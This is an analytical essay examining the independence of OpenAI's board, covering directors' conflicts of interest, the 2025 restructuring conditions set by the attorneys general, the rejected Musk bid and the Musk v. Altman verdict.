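OpenAI's page on its structure lists Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors but doesn't define the term. OpenAI's 2019 rules had required only that most directors hold no financial stake in the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has a fuller definition, which OpenAI accepted for the board of OpenAI Group. Under that definition, independent directors can't be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The Group's board decides who qualifies.

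California's definition considers whether a director works for the company and whether the director has outside interests that the board's decisions could help or hurt. It doesn't consider whether directors are willing and able to overrule the chief executive or the investors. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had no job or equity at OpenAI in 2023 and were willing to fire Altman, but they still had to take him back.

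The three directors of November 2023 largely met the formal criteria for independence, though their outside interests were more complicated. None of them worked at OpenAI. D'Angelo held no equity, and if the 2019 rule still applied, at most one of the three could have held any.

### Sierra, Poe and Andreessen Horowitz

Taylor co-founded Sierra in March 2023, eight months before he joined OpenAI's board, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor talks AI agents*. Fortune (2024) reported that a typical Sierra agent uses four or five AI models when it receives a message, including some from OpenAI and Microsoft. Taylor therefore chaired OpenAI while running a company that relied partly on technology from OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft.

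Taylor discussed the conflict publicly when Sierra launched in February 2024, as Robison reported in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself* (2024). He said Sierra was one of OpenAI's customers and also used other suppliers. He didn't consider it a competitor, because it made a product for businesses and was not trying to build AGI. He said his job at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations, and that he would recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

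Recusal would work well for a contract between the two companies, but it would be harder to apply to decisions about how quickly OpenAI releases new models or whether it sells its own agents to businesses. Those decisions could affect Sierra, and a chair can hardly stay out of all of them. This is an inference from what Sierra does, not evidence that Taylor has favoured his company. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy the month after the interview but didn't explain in its announcement how the policy applies to him.

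The overlap has probably grown since then. When two bankers joined the boards in July 2026, Taylor said their experience would help "as OpenAI serves more businesses", according to the OpenAI Foundation. Sierra also sells to businesses. The two companies share an investor, Sequoia Capital. It helped fund Sierra's first $110 million, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* lists it among OpenAI's shareholders.

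As Robison pointed out, Reid Hoffman had held himself to a stricter standard when he left the board to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. But D'Angelo kept his seat while Quora was offering AI chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Chairman Bret Taylor Launches AI Chatbot Startup Sierra*.

Quora's chatbot service, Poe, could compete with ChatGPT for users, so D'Angelo might have benefited from some decisions that hurt OpenAI. That is also an inference, and a rival product would not suggest that he was too close to Altman.

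Summers had a more direct tie to OpenAI's investors. Confino (2023) reported that since 2011 he had been a special adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI. This role matters more here than his seats on other companies' boards, because OpenAI's charity existed partly to stop investors' returns from taking priority over the mission.

Summers's advisory role at Andreessen Horowitz may have become an actual conflict of interest in 2025. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, and the firm was among the shareholders who benefited. Summers was still a director, and OpenAI says the board approved the terms unanimously. If he was also still advising the firm, he had good reason to recuse himself, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any recusals.

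### What observers thought in 2023

Confino called the new board "more favorable" to Altman. Platformer argued that the concessions the former directors had won left Altman with a worse deal than he'd had on the day he was fired. Both descriptions are fair, since the new board was much friendlier to Altman than the four directors who had fired him, but he had less formal power over it than over the old one.

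Executive recruiters worried more about who was missing from the board. In MacLellan's *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (2023), Greg Lau of RSR Partners said that Summers and Taylor would "bring a sense of order", but he thought the board also needed people who understood AI and the debate about where it was going. Patricia Lenkov, who runs Agility Executive Search, wanted directors with legal and cybersecurity knowledge, more governance experience and perspectives from outside the United States. She also thought three people were too few to guard against groupthink. MacLellan pointed out that the board was now all male as well as all white, though she expected it to grow.

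Lenkov also said the directors should express their "unequivocal support for Sam Altman", so that employees could get back to work. That would have reassured the staff, but the board had just agreed to investigate why Altman was fired, and promising him support would have prejudged one of the investigation's main questions.

Her advice on succession would have done more for the board's independence. She wanted OpenAI to have "not only a Plan B but a Plan C" for replacing its chief executive. The former directors had no successor who would stand by their decision. A board with a credible successor can refuse a chief executive much more easily.

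Some employees were worried too. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She was right about the initial board, since none of its three members had a background in AI safety. OpenAI partly fixed this in August 2024 by adding Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, to the board. Kolter testified for OpenAI that he had not seen it put profit ahead of safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He spoke as an insider, but only about the period after he joined.

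The complaint that the board was too close to Microsoft came later, mostly from Musk's side. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, thought it "seems weird" to treat Nadella's efforts to stabilise OpenAI and protect Microsoft's investment as improper. She had a point about Nadella, who was looking after his own company, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's directors were free to ignore him.

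### Refusing Musk's offer

In February 2025 a group led by Musk's AI company, xAI, formally offered to take over OpenAI. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) put the price at $97.4 billion. The board, chaired by Taylor, rejected the offer. Taylor had earlier made Musk go through with buying Twitter.

Taylor explained the refusal when he testified on 12 May 2026. He said he had been "surprised" by the offer because Musk was already suing OpenAI in defence of its charitable purpose and now wanted for-profit investors to buy the charity. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that Taylor found this contrary to the "spirit of the lawsuit". According to Lopatto, Taylor also testified that the directors did not think one person should control the mission.

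The board was willing to turn down a very large sum from an outsider, Elon Musk. The refusal doesn't seem to have hurt the charity financially, since OpenAI's lawyers valued its stake at about $200 billion during the trial. But Altman opposed Musk too, and testified that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demands for control years earlier. The directors did not have to overrule their chief executive to reject the bid, so the rejection is weak evidence of whether they would. Their stated reason, that no one person should control the mission, also implies that the board has to be able to dismiss Altman.

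### The plan to give up control

The restructuring was a better test of the board's independence, because investors wanted a change that the charity's directors could refuse. The plan announced in December 2024 would have ended the charity's control of OpenAI. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out.

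OpenAI (2025) gave the directors more of the credit. In a letter to California's attorney general that May, it wrote that the board had decided to keep the charity in control after "serious deliberation", talks with civic leaders and discussions with both attorneys general. The two accounts are compatible, but the directors kept their authority over the company only after officials who could have challenged the deal in court had intervened.

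A director could have supported the original plan in good faith. OpenAI needed a great deal of capital, and a charity might reasonably give up control of a company for enough money to pursue its mission in other ways. But by selling control, the charity would have lost the power to stop a dangerous product, a serious loss for an organization set up to make AI safe.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert witness for Musk, whose lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour. He said the charity had given up significant value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return, according to The Mendocino Voice. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether a charity with a stake of around $200 billion lacked money for any part of its mission, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

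Schizer based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, and the first of the two deals predated Taylor's appointment. There is also evidence against his view of the 2025 deal. OpenAI's board had independent financial advisers, and Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal before she decided not to object. Her decision makes it unlikely that the directors simply gave the charity's assets away. It is weaker evidence that they were independent, because she had spent a year pressing for better terms.

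### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Kolter also became a director of OpenAI Group. OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". This has practical advantages, because directors who oversee the company's business will know much more about it than directors who meet separately. But it also means that most of the Foundation's directors now supervise a board they sit on.

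Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The former board tried to in November 2023 but had to back down within five days, which tends to support his argument.

The attorneys general had anticipated some of these problems. Their conditions fall into several groups:

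| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them |
| Independence | Most of the Group's directors must be independent, as must all members of its audit, pay and nominating committees |
| Safety decisions | The Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model |
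| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must have no seat on the Group's board |
| Training | Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training on their duties to each |

The committee's power to halt a release is the strongest of these. It applies even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits, so the directors don't have to prove that management broke a rule. The training looks much weaker, because the Group's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

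The Foundation's power over the Group's directors is also limited. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan, describes the Foundation's right to fire them as "non-exclusive", so someone else, presumably the shareholders, can fire them too. A Group director who sided with the Foundation against investors might have to worry about being removed.

OpenAI appears to have met the deadline for separate directors under Delaware's wording of the condition. Christiano, like Kolter, is only an observer on the Group's board, so together they make up the required number. California's wording is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025. If "current" refers to that date, one of the existing directors also had to leave the Group's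 board. The OpenAI Foundation didn't mention any such move when it announced Christiano's appointment.

Christiano has at least been willing to disagree in public. Two months after joining, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He said of AI companies' work on improving their algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." A rubber-stamp director would be unlikely to say that. But he has no vote on the Group's board, and speaking against the industry's plans is easier than stopping one of OpenAI's.

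Christiano also accepted a broader recusal than Taylor's. He remained an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but he stays out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there, so nobody has to decide case by case whether he has a conflict. Taylor couldn't recuse himself that broadly at OpenAI and still chair its board.

The safety committee may lack the means to use its powers. After the restructuring, it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. He wanted OpenAI to hire people to run the committee's work and to appoint more independent directors who understood AI safety. Christiano's appointment partly met the second request.

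McCauley's testimony suggests that the board's access to information could be an even bigger problem. She said OpenAI's structure had depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, but she and other directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted the "misunderstandings". McCauley was describing the earlier board, so her evidence can't establish how Altman treats the present one. But the attorneys general only partly addressed the weakness she described. They gave Kolter the right to attend the Group's board meetings and receive whatever its directors receive, but that won't help if management withholds information from the directors too.

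The Foundation's wealth also now consists largely of shares in the company it supervises. Taylor testified that being able to sell some of them had let it do more charitable work, including research on Alzheimer's disease. But delaying a profitable product could now cost the charity money too, so even directors who own no shares may hesitate to delay one.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

The trial aired much of this evidence but settled none of it. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. His claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which KTVU reported had time limits of two to three years. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

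The case was decided on timing, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether the board was independent. Schizer's testimony about what nonprofit directors should do came closest to the question of independence, but the jury never had to accept or reject it. Even if Musk wins his appeal, a new trial would be about what Altman, Brockman and OpenAI did with a charity he had helped to fund, and might not settle whether Taylor's board could stand up to them.
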